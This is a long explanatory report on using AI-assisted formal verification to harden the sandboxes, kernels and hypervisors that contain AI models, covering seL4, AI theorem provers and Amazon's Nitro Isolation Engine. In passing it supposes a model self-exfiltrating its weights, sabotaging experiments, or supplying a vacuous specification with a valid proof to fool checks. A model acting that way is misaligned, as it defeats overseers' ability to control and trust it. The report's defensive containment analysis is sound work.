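# Can AI-Assisted Formal Verification Harden the Infrastructure That Contains Advanced AI Models?

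## What keeps a model contained, and what a proof about software says

Containment, in AI security, means the technical limits on what a running AI model can read, change or communicate with, whatever the model tries. These limits come from ordinary computing infrastructure, such as operating systems, virtual machines, network equipment and access control lists. Most of it is software, and software contains mistakes. Formal verification can rule out some of those mistakes by proving mathematically that a program or design meets a precise specification in every case the mathematical model covers. Computer scientists have done this for decades, but seldom, because specialists needed years to write the proofs. AI systems now write proofs too, which raises the practical questions of how much of a containment boundary people could prove correct and how much they would then know about it.

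### The layers between a model and the outside world

A language model turns text into more text. It can affect anything else only through a surrounding program that carries out the actions specified in its output, such as running a command or fetching a web page. Engineers call this program the agent framework, or harness, and call the model and framework together an agent. The framework is the innermost layer of containment because it determines which files and tools the model can use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such frameworks, describes two arrangements. Agents like OpenAI's Codex run each task in a separate cloud environment with its own copy of the files, restricted network access and a limit on computing resources. Anthropic's Claude Code has permission modes that range from full autonomy to requiring a person to approve every tool call.

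Engineers put a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code, around the framework or around the code it runs. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies, which is the main difference between them. The most common kind relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and access rights. A container, for example, is a group of programs to which the kernel shows only part of the machine. The second kind relies on a language runtime, such as WebAssembly's, which confines each program to its own stretch of memory. The third gives each workload a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel.

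All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can break the isolation of all of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore recommends stronger isolation for agents that execute code they have generated. One option is gVisor, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most requests before they reach the real one, though this slows the workload somewhat. Another is Kata Containers, which wraps each workload in a lightweight virtual machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox gives complete protection only if every relevant effect passes through it. A helper tool that runs outside the sandbox on the agent's behalf breaks that condition, no matter how good the sandbox's own code is.

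Virtual machines depend in turn on a hypervisor, the software that runs several of them on one computer and keeps them apart. Commercial hypervisors are designed to separate customers from one another. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor designed for powerful AI models, arguing that a hostile model might study the hypervisor itself and that familiar virtualization techniques would not be enough.

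The firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware directly, and the chips sit below the hypervisor. Some recent processors can keep a virtual machine's memory private even from the hypervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this feature of Arm chips to put an agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The agent can reach the outside only through a network connection and a file system, both served by the supervisor's machine. The rules on files and network traffic should therefore hold even if the agent takes over its entire operating system. In the prototype, the connection between the two machines carried 51 to 70 per cent less data per second than a connection inside a single virtual machine, though the researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks.

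Even a perfectly isolated machine can do harm through a connection somebody gave it on purpose, so network rules and permissions form a separate layer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists stronger sandboxes for model-generated code, network isolation, fewer standing privileges and more monitoring. OpenAI designed the network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a path to the internet. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent a short-lived identity with rights for one task, rather than all of its user's permissions.

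The outermost layer is the people who administer the machines, approve requests and enter the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, calls for two people to authorize any critical operation on a protected model, and for stricter vetting of people with more access. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who must approve a flood of agent requests will tire and start approving them without proper review, and no proof about software addresses that problem.

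### Keeping a model in and keeping thieves out

These layers serve two aims that people often confuse. One is to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who had them and suitable hardware could run the model. The other is to stop the model itself from doing what its operators have not allowed, including trying to send out its own weights, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) calls self-exfiltration.

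Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly to defend against theft by a state operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people with years to work and up to $1 billion. They count misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat and say the defences overlap substantially, but the draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

Protecting weights from theft and containing the model are overlapping aims, but a proof that serves one may contribute nothing to the other. A physical cap on how much data can leave the room where the weights are stored works the same way against a thief and against the model. However, a thief has to get in, while the model is already inside with legitimate work to do. Encrypting weights everywhere except within the chip defeats someone who taps a cable, but it does little about an agent that has permission to run code on the cluster and uses it to sabotage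 an experiment. Monitoring helps contain the model, and AI companies can sometimes do more of it than cloud companies can. As Gekker and colleagues observe, an AI company running its own models internally has less need to hide the traffic from the data centre's operator, and so can inspect it.

Gekker and colleagues gathered the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked formal verification ninth in importance among priorities for AI security. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company whose products fit this recommendation. The suggested projects illustrate what a useful theorem for containment would look like. One would prove that a given machine or agent cannot upload more than a stated amount of data, and another would prove which computers in a data centre can pass information to which others. Gekker and colleagues expect proofs to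 secure only the parts of the system that people can define formally, not to remove every risk.

### One small function

The basic ideas fit into a very small program. An array is a row of items in memory, numbered from 0, so an array *a* of length *n* has positions 0 to *n* − 1. This function returns item *i*:

```
read(a, n, i):
    if 0 ≤ i and i < n:   return a[i]
    otherwise:            return "error"
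```

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Here it might require that the function never read memory outside the array and that it return *a*[*i*] whenever 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. The first requirement is an instance of memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. The second is needed because a function that always returned "error" would satisfy the first.

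The proof has two cases. If 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, the function reads position *i*, which lies inside the array, and returns the value there. Otherwise, the function reads nothing. These cases cover every *i* and every *n*, so the two clauses always hold. Testing every value is impractical because a 64-bit index has about 18 billion billion of them, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all on one array. Testers therefore try only a few. If the programmer had written *i* ≤ *n* instead of *i* < *n*, tests at positions 0, 5 and 400 of a long array would all succeed, and only a test at exactly *i* = *n* would touch the memory just past the end. An attempted proof would fail at that value, because 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* does not imply *i* < *n*.

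An automatic solver can find this without help. For the faulty version, the programmer asks it for values with 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* for which *i* < *n* is false, and it returns a counterexample such as *i* = *n* = 10. For the correct version, it establishes that no counterexample exists, which amounts to a proof. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a tool that applies the solver Z3 to rules written in a small policy language, out of concern that an AI agent might write an access policy that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs.

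Solvers can run out of time or memory on harder statements. For those, a person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A small program called a proof checker then accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

The array proof also assumes that *n* is the length of the array. If another part of the program passes *n* = 100 with an array of ten items, the function will allow a read at position 50, past the end of the array. The proof is still valid, but its premise is false, and someone has to prove that premise separately for every place that calls the function. The compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, and the processor must also work correctly. The trusted computing base is everything that has to be right for a guarantee to hold, including the parts nobody proved.

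Good papers list these assumptions. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves a security property of the small operating-system kernel seL4, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code are correct. Abdollahi and colleagues, who contribute a design and a prototype, have a longer list that covers the hardware, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, including its kernel and the programs that serve files. They exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of remote services that the user has authorized.

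Nobody would want to argue case by case through a whole kernel in this way. The usual method is to write a simpler abstract model of the system, prove the security property of the model, and then prove that the real code refines it, meaning that the code never does anything the model does not allow. Murray and colleagues state refinement as a formula. For the C code *C*, the abstract model *A*, every starting state *s* and every sequence of events *e*:

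execution(*C*, *s*, *e*) ⊆ execution(*A*, *s*, *e*)

Each side is the set of states the system can reach, and ⊆ means that the first set lies within the second. They estimate that proving security on the abstract model took about a tenth of the effort of proving it on the C code.

### From safe reads to noninterference

Now suppose the array holds private messages, one slot for each of ten users, and user 3 requests item 7. The index is in range and the read is memory-safe, but the function returns someone else's message. The proof is still valid, because the specification didn't cover whether the caller was allowed to see the data.

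A stricter specification would require the function to return a message only to its owner. Proving this is hardly more difficult, though the proof now assumes that the table of owners is correct. A function that meets this specification could still leak information. If it replies "not yours" when another user's slot is full and "empty" when it is not, User 3 can find out who has mail without ever seeing a forbidden message.

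Noninterference excludes this. It is the property that what one party does or holds makes no difference to what another can observe. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it, and Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, sets out how they made it provable one step at a time. Write *s* ~ *t* when two states of the system look alike to a given observer, so that everything the observer can see is the same in both. The central condition, for permitted steps that take *s* to *s*′ and *t* to *t*′, is:

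if *s* ~ *t*, then *s*′ ~ *t*′

In the example, let slot 7 be full in *s* and empty in *t*, with everything else equal. User 3 sees no difference, so *s* ~ *t*. After user 3 asks for item 7, the screen shows "not yours" if the system started in *s* and "empty" if it started in *t*. The new states look different to user 3, so the condition fails. If the function gives the same refusal in both cases, the condition holds for this request.

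A condition on single steps is enough because it applies again at every step, so states that look alike to the observer still look alike after a run of any length. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017), a survey of kernels built to keep programs apart, gives two companion conditions. States that look alike must give the observer the same outputs, and a step by a party with no right to send the observer information must not change the observer's view.

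Real systems have to let some information through, and the version that Murray and colleagues proved allows for that. What a compartment contains after a step may depend on its own earlier contents and on the scheduler that shares out processor time. It may also depend on the compartment now running, but only if the policy lets that compartment send information to the first. The guarantee therefore depends on the policy. If the policy let an agent send anything to the internet, the theorem would still be true but would not help contain the agent.

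Memory safety is related to noninterference. Barthe cites a proof that memory-safe programs neither change nor depend on parts of memory they cannot reach. Noninterference in general compares two possible runs, so no record of a single run can show that it failed. This means that code can leak information even when it refines a model that does not. For example, an abstract model might be allowed to answer "yes" or "no" at random, so that the answer carries no information. Code that answers "yes" exactly when slot 7 is full does only what the model allows, so it refines the model, but it reveals whether the slot is full. Murray and colleagues prevent this by using a definition that requires all possible outcomes to look alike to the observer. The model in this example fails that test because the observer can see which answer it gives, and any code that refines a model that passes will also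 pass.

The relation ~ covers only what the mathematical model describes. If the model has no clock, two states count as alike even when one takes longer to respond. A side channel leaks information through timing, power or shared hardware instead of normal outputs, and a proof covers it only if someone has written it into the model. The seL4 proof leaves out fine-grained timing, but some researchers do model side channels. Barthe, for example, describes a policy for cryptographic code that assumes an attacker sees every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses.

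### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) explained that for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them. Verifying the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann expected AI to make proofs cheaper. Language models make things up, which is a serious fault in most uses, but he argued that it matters very little when they write proofs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker also lets people accept the result without trusting the author or reading the proof.

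A proof checker checks each step mechanically, regardless of who wrote the proof or why, whereas a human reviewer could accept a plausible argument with a hole in it. This matters more for containment than for everyday software, because an AI company might well want one model to verify the software that contains another model, or its own successor.

The checker cannot determine whether the statement was worth proving. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification, but considers the risk of letting AI help write that too manageable. That seems too relaxed when the AI is untrusted. A model that wrote both the specification and the proof could supply the array function that always returns "error", with a valid proof that it never reads out of bounds. People have to read the specification themselves or get it from a source they trust. The checker, though small, is also software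 and belongs in the trusted computing base.

So the word "verified" tells a reader little about a piece of containment software until five questions have answers:

1. What was proved? Memory safety, correct behaviour and noninterference are very different achievements.
2. About which artefact? It may be an abstract model, the source code, or the compiled program that the machine runs.
3. Under which assumptions? These include the trusted computing base, the required configuration and whatever the model leaves out, such as timing.
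4. At what cost? Besides the labour or computing time spent on the proof, a verified system may run more slowly or have to give up features.
5. Which layer does it cover, and does that layer help to keep a model in, to keep thieves out, or both?

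## seL4: a kernel proved by hand, and AI provers tested on it

Because so many layers of containment depend on the kernel, it is an obvious first target for proof. In July 2009, seL4 became the first general-purpose kernel with a proof that its C code meets its specification. It is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, Heiser (2026) puts the kernel's current size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

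A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies one object and the holder's rights over it. Two programs with no shared channel cannot communicate. If an untrusted program's only channel leads to a firewall, the kernel forces all its traffic through the firewall. The proofs about the kernel do not cover whether the firewall filters correctly.

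### From specification to machine code

The original proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how they differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any program that is ready to run, or leaves the processor idle. In the executable specification, it goes through the queues from highest priority to lowest and takes the first program that is ready. The C code does the same with pointers and machine words. The abstract specification always permits idling, so on its own it would allow a scheduler that never ran anything, which the executable specification rules out.

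Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. To prove each refinement, they defined a relation *R* between the states of the two descriptions. Suppose *R* links a detailed state *s* to an abstract state *σ*. For every step the detailed system can take from *s* to some *s*′, the abstract system must have a step from *σ* to some *σ*′ that *R* links to *s*′. If this holds for every kind of step, then every run of the detailed system has a matching abstract run.

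The proof allows for user programs that change anything they can access, in any way. The theorem therefore covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones, as containment requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, no sequence of requests can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

Later work extended the chain of proofs in both directions. Below the C code, an automatic toolchain proves that the compiled program behaves as the C proof requires. It does this for some versions of seL4, whose users therefore don't have to trust the compiler. The toolchain relies partly on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* rates as giving less assurance than Isabelle.

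Researchers also proved that seL4's abstract specification can enforce integrity (no program changes data without authorization) and confidentiality (no program learns data without authorization). Refinement extends both properties to the code, but they hold only if the system is configured correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that confidentiality applies between scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that take separate turns on the processor, rather than between every pair of programs. Some versions include a tool that reads a description of who may access what and provably configures the system to match.

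### What the proofs cover and what they assume

Each proof applies to a particular processor type and build settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two results the Foundation announced in *seL4 News* in 2026. "No" means the Foundation lists no such proof or feature for that version.

| Verified version | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C | Hosts virtual machines |
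|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes (completed 2026) | No | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with real-time features | Yes (2026) | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the shortcut for common messages | No | No | No |

The 64-bit Arm version is the most useful for containing a model, because it can host virtual machines and now has both security proofs. Extending the proofs to it took new techniques. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, the company that did the work, writes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that a virtual machine's data can remain in the processor's registers when the kernel switches to another program, and that the proof has to account for that data. The version for x86, the processor type in many servers, has no security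 proof and no verified hypervisor mode. All the proofs cover only one processor core, but server chips have many.

The assumptions behind the proofs matter as much as the table. According to the seL4 Foundation, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, which researchers are still working on.

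The proofs assume that devices that read and write memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly, so somebody has to verify their drivers separately. This is the most awkward assumption for AI, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models access memory this way, as do network cards. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict what memory a device reaches, but none of the proofs covers it.

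seL4's record suggests that these lists do show where the mistakes are. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, developers found defects in unverified versions, including the multicore one, and small defects in every category of unproved code in the verified versions. Version 17 of the kernel, released in 2026, fixed more problems outside the scope of the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them. The Foundation is reporting on its own product here, but it is unusually open about the defects it did find.

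### What the proofs cost

The original proof took Klein and colleagues about 20 person-years. They spent about nine on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 on the proof specific to seL4, five times the 2.2 person-years it took to design and write the kernel. The proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues expected that, with the tools already built, proving a similar kernel would take about six person-years.

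Proving the C code correct also helped the researchers find bugs in it. Student projects and work on another processor had uncovered 16 defects before the proof began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, though some of them could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

More than half of all the work specific to seL4 went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every kernel operation. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took eight person-years, and invariants accounted for 80 per cent of that.

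Heiser cites research showing that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. The proofs now run to well over a million lines. People could not have extended this method to something like Linux.

### Language models on seL4's theorems

A person proving a theorem in Isabelle enters one command at a time. Each command names a method, such as simplification, and often some lemmas, which are smaller results already proved. Isabelle applies the command and shows the proof state, which is what remains to be proved. In two studies from 2026, language models received the statements of seL4 theorems and tried to prove them by writing these commands.

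In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained two small open models to choose the next command in a proof. The larger was Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters. For training data, they replayed the human proofs of about 26,000 seL4 theorems and recorded 181,887 pairs, each containing a proof state and the command that followed.

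Their system searches a tree of possible proofs:

1. The model proposes 128 commands for each of up to five promising proof states, and Isabelle tries them.
2. A repair program works on the commands that fail. If a command names a lemma that does not exist, the program substitutes the real lemmas with the most similar names. If the method does not fit, it tries the same lemmas with other common methods.
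3. Two tools look for counterexamples to the new proof states, and the system drops any state that they show to be false. It also drops duplicates.
4. The system ranks the remaining states by how probable the model considered the commands that led to them, averaged over the length of the proof, and continues from the best.
5. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's existing automatic prover, tries to finish from the 16 best states.

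With Mistral-7B, the system proved 2,167 theorems it had not seen in training. He and colleagues report this as 77.6 per cent, but their later count of 692 unproved theorems implies about 76 per cent. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 per cent, and two earlier methods based on language models each proved less than 8 per cent. Theorems similar to the training examples might have inflated the result, but the system still proved 69.8 per cent of a separate set of theorems from parts of the project it had never seen.

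It failed mostly on theorems with long proofs. It proved only about a fifth of those whose human proofs exceeded ten lines, and the proofs it could replace made up 36.2 per cent of the human-written lines. In failed searches, 61 per cent of the commands that Isabelle rejected referred to lemmas, methods or constants that did not exist in that context. Most failed searches made a good deal of progress before they ran out of attempts.

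In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had their model write each proof in one go, with no automatic repair. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, another small open model, on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of how the step changed the proof state. They wanted the model to keep track of the state without consulting Isabelle. The model had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, and one accepted proof counted as success.

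It proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.7 per cent, and 37.1 per cent with five attempts at each. The best earlier result on seL4 that Zhang and colleagues cite was 27.1 per cent, with GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. The model proved 72 per cent of the theorems about one interface for describing access rights. It did worse on the two groups that matter most for containment, proving 43 per cent of the theorems on confidentiality and 28 per cent (13 of 46) of those linking the specification to the C code.

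Zhang and colleagues also gave this model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof of each theorem had used. On a sample of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this help and 24 without. Finding the right lemmas among thousands is a large part of the work, so the 51.7 per cent figure is the model's success rate when an expert has already found them. The system that He and colleagues built had no such list, which makes its higher score more impressive, though the two sets of theorems differ.

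Neither result shows the limit of what AI can do now. Both teams chose small models because they are cheap to run many times. He and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a theorem that a human had proved in three steps, and both failed, even after several rounds of error messages. But this was only one theorem, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. The surrounding tools also make a large difference. The general-purpose model DeepSeek v3.2 proved 5.5 per cent of 200 theorems unaided, and 52 per cent once He and colleagues added tree search, Sledgehammer and a way of looking up relevant lemmas.

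A later system, *PROMISE* (2026), also looks up related proofs as it searches. Its test uses 223 seL4 theorems, including some on access control and information flow. A theorem counts as solved only if the whole file containing it still passes Isabelle's checks with the new proof in place, which is closer to what a team maintaining the kernel would need.

### Why a new kernel is harder

Almost every theorem in these tests was known to be true, because a person had already proved it. People had also written the specification, found the invariants and divided the argument into manageable lemmas. Someone verifying a new kernel has to do all of this first.

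The way seL4 reuses memory shows what finding an invariant involves. Before the kernel turns a block of memory to a new purpose, it must be certain that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching the whole machine for references would be slow. Instead, seL4 keeps a family tree of capabilities, recording which one came from which, and checks only whether the capability for that block has any descendants. Klein and colleagues explain why this quick check is enough. It depends on three invariants, given here in simplified form:

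- If an object refers to other objects, some capability points to it.
- Any capability that points to an object in the block is a descendant of the block's own capability.
- If one object refers to another, the second leads back to the first.

Suppose the block's capability has no descendants. Then, by the second invariant, no capability points to anything in the block. By the first, nothing in the block refers to other objects. No outside object refers into the block either, because the third invariant would then require a reference from the block back out. The memory is therefore safe to reuse.

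None of these statements appears in the C code. Somebody had to think of them and show that every other kernel operation preserves them. seL4 needed more than 150 invariants, many interdependent. When the developers added a new kind of capability, it broke some of the existing invariants. The change affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but verifying it again took about a person-year.

The specification also changes during the work. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of them related to bugs. While the specification is still changing, a failed proof might mean that the code is wrong, the specification is wrong, an invariant is too weak, or the prover has not found the argument. Counterexample tools can settle some cases. He and colleagues found genuine counterexamples to 23 of 241 unproved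 theorems, probably because extracting those theorems had dropped an assumption. A tool can show that a statement is false, but the right correction depends on what the kernel is supposed to do.

He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 71.1 per cent of the effort of writing proofs. They gave it the opening lines of human proofs and measured how much it could complete. The figure is useful for maintenance, where a team changes some code or moves the kernel to a new processor and has to redo many proofs whose statements stay much the same. It is of little use for estimating the effort of verifying a new hypervisor, because it leaves out the work of writing the specification and the invariants.

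### What a model's workload would still need

Even a perfect kernel would not be enough to run an AI agent. An agent that writes and tests software needs files, a network connection and programs such as compilers. seL4, which Heiser calls "the assembly language of OSes", supplies none of these.

LionsOS, an open-source system from the University of New South Wales, adds many of the missing parts as small separate programs on top of seL4. Its driver for one common Ethernet controller has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. If LionsOS has no driver of its own for a device, it can run the Linux one inside a virtual machine. Its developers expect to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027. Until then, the proofs about seL4 guarantee that these programs are isolated from each other, but not that each one works correctly.

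LionsOS also fixes its components and their connections when the system is configured. That suits a car or an aircraft, but an AI company needs to create and destroy sandboxes constantly. Talks in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 programme show that much of this work is still at the research stage. One describes Carrels, a prototype that can start, stop and move isolated applications while the system runs. Another proposes a new start-up process because the current one does not fit the firmware of modern servers. A third reports that the usual way of running seL4 on several cores adds around 50 per cent overhead to critical operations, and suggests running a separate kernel on each core instead. Researchers are working on a proof for that design. Meanwhile, the company Neutrality is building Atoll, a commercial cloud platform based on seL4, with a proof that customers' workloads are isolated from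 one another.

The quickest way to use seL4 for containment would probably be to run an agent and an ordinary copy of Linux inside a virtual machine on the 64-bit Arm version of seL4. The virtual machine's only outside connection would be to a small filtering program. Under the assumptions above, an agent that took over its entire copy of Linux would still have to go through the filter. The company would need to verify the filter and decide what it should let through.

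seL4 is currently much closer to hosting the sandbox where an agent runs its commands than to running the machine that holds the model's weights, because running the model requires an accelerator. In September 2025, *TS R&D Update* (Heiser, 2025) listed GPU support only for two-dimensional graphics, through a Linux driver in a virtual machine. A company could in principle run an AI accelerator's driver the same way, but the accelerator would have direct access to memory, and seL4's proofs don't cover the IOMMU that should restrict that access. Heiser's group is working on a model of the IOMMU for seL4.

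## Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine: a proved hypervisor component in commercial use

A laboratory that wanted to contain agents with seL4 would have to build much of the surrounding system itself, but it can already rent virtual machines whose isolation depends partly on a machine-checked proof. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and released it in June 2026 on the first virtual machines to use Graviton5, its Arm-based processor. The engine is a small, always-on component written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. InfoQ (2026) reported that no other major public cloud had put formally verified hypervisor isolation into production.

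### Taking power away from the hypervisor

The processor translates every memory address that a virtual machine uses in two steps. The operating system inside the virtual machine controls the first step, which converts a program's address to a position in what looks like the machine's own memory. The second step converts that position to a location in the server's real memory, using a table that the virtual machine cannot change. Memory is divided into fixed-size blocks called pages. If no entry in that table points to a page, no program in the virtual machine can read or write the page through the processor.

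Before Graviton5, the Nitro Hypervisor enforced this separation on AWS servers and did many other jobs. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, published with the June release, mentions business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features among these. The hypervisor's developers had not designed it for verification.

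AWS therefore moved control of the second tables into the new engine, which runs beneath the hypervisor, and removed the hypervisor's direct access to its guests, the virtual machines. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory each gets, when each runs and when to move one to another server. For anything that involves a guest's state, it must send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine controls all access to guests' memory, processor registers and input/output devices.

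The computer scientist John Rushby proposed this division in 1981 under the name "separation kernel". A small component enforces the isolation, and other software decides what to isolate. The small component is easier to verify partly because it has less code, but the division also reduces what the proof has to cover. If the hypervisor could write to the tables itself, a mistake anywhere in it might break the isolation, so the proof would have to cover all of it. Because the hypervisor has to go through the engine, the proof can instead show that the isolation holds whatever requests the hypervisor sends. Saidi, an AWS vice president, said in a talk transcribed in Zenn's *re:Invent 2025* that the proofs account for every possible action by the hypervisor and the guests. AWS can therefore change how it schedules virtual machines without redoing the proof. A faulty hypervisor could still fail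 to run a customer's machine, because the hypervisor controls whether the machine runs.

The developers also restricted the language, writing the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which function to call while it is running. They then defined exactly what every μRust program means in Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle they used. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", which relaxes the compiler's usual memory checks. Saidi said the proofs cover these sections too.

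### Mapping one page

Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced proofs of three kinds of property: functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity. Mapping a page, which gives a virtual machine the use of a block of real memory, involves all three. Here is a simplified version, written as an illustration and not taken from Amazon's code. *A* is the virtual machine, *g* is an address as *A* sees it, and *p* is a page of real memory:

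```
map(A, g, p):
    if p is in use, or A already has a page at g:   return "error"
    fill p with zeroes
    record A as the owner of p
    point g to p in A's table
    return "done"
```

Functional correctness means that the code does what its specification requires. Amazon writes each specification as a contract, with a precondition that must hold before the code runs and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. For this function, the precondition might be that the tables and the ownership records agree. The postcondition would have two cases. If *p* was free and *A* had nothing at *g*, *p* now contains only zeroes, belongs to *A* and appears in *A*'s table at *g*. Otherwise, the function replies "error" and changes nothing. Amazon's contracts also require the code to finish, so proving one establishes termination, memory safety and the absence of runtime errors.

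To prove a contract, Isabelle computes the code's weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the code to run properly and end in an acceptable state. Amazon Science gives the example of adding *x* and *y*, where the sum must not be too large for the computer to store. With 8-bit numbers, which go up to 255, the weakest precondition is *x* + *y* ≤ 255. The team must then prove that the contract's precondition implies this. If the contract allowed *x* = 200 and *y* = 100, the proof would fail, and the team would have to add a check to the code or tighten the contract.

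A contract also has to account for all the memory that the function leaves alone. Amazon uses separation logic for this. In separation logic, *P* ∗ *Q* means that *P* and *Q* are true of separate parts of memory, and {*P*} *c* {*Q*} means that if *P* holds before the code *c* runs, *Q* holds afterwards. One rule does much of the work:

if {*P*} *c* {*Q*}, then {*P* ∗ *R*} *c* {*Q* ∗ *R*}

Here *R* can describe anything in the rest of memory. Once the team has proved what mapping does to page *p* and the few records involved, the rule guarantees that everything else stays the same. Contracts can still become very long. Amazon Science published the one for a virtual processor's request to turn itself on when it is already on. The engine only has to report that the processor is on and change nothing, but the contract must also describe the state after all the checks the request has passed.

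Confidentiality is a form of noninterference, so two states that look alike to an observer must still look alike after each step. Suppose page *p* last belonged to a virtual machine that has since shut down, and states *s* and *t* differ only in the data that machine left there. *A* cannot see free pages, so *s* ~ *t*. The function fills the page with zeroes, so the new states also look the same to *A*. Otherwise, *A* could read the old data after the step and tell the two states apart.

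The confidentiality proof can also catch a mistake in the contract. If the contract did not require zeroes, a function that left the old data in place would still be functionally correct, but the confidentiality proof would fail.

A guest has to reveal some information for the server to work. If it asks for a second virtual processor, for instance, the hypervisor has to know so that it can schedule that processor. Amazon therefore proves confidentiality "up to" permitted disclosures. If *d*(*s*) stands for the information that a step may reveal in state *s*, a common way to write such a property is:

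if *s* ~ *t* and *d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*), then *s*′ ~ *t*′

The observer may learn *d* but nothing else. As with seL4's information-flow policy, the theorem is only as strong as the choice of *d*.

Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine does not affect the private state of another. For every machine *B* other than *A*, mapping a page to *A* must satisfy:

private(*B*, *s*′) = private(*B*, *s*)

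The first line of the function ensures this by rejecting any page already in use. Without that check, filling *p* with zeroes could erase *B*'s data.

Amazon proves confidentiality and integrity on a more abstract specification, in which each hypercall happens in one indivisible step, and links this specification to the detailed contracts by refinement. On a real server, several of the 192 cores can call the engine at once, so it coordinates them with locks, including ticket locks, which serve cores in order of arrival. Amazon proved these mechanisms correct with two other tools: Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time, and Verus, which automatically checks Rust code against a mathematical specification. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Amazon's use of Verus on key components of the engine.

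The seL4 proofs cover only one core, so a proof that holds on a 192-core server would be a considerable advance. Amazon's proof holds there only if its results about locks justify treating each hypercall as a single step. That step in the argument most needs outside review, and Amazon Science left its explanation of concurrent code for a later article.

### What the proof covers

The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 by June 2026, comparable in size to the seL4 proof. Much of this describes how the Graviton5 processor works, what the Rust code does and what security means. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports that an ordinary laptop checked a version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour. Rechecking the proof after a change to the code is therefore quick, though Amazon's accounts do not state how much labour it took to write the proof.

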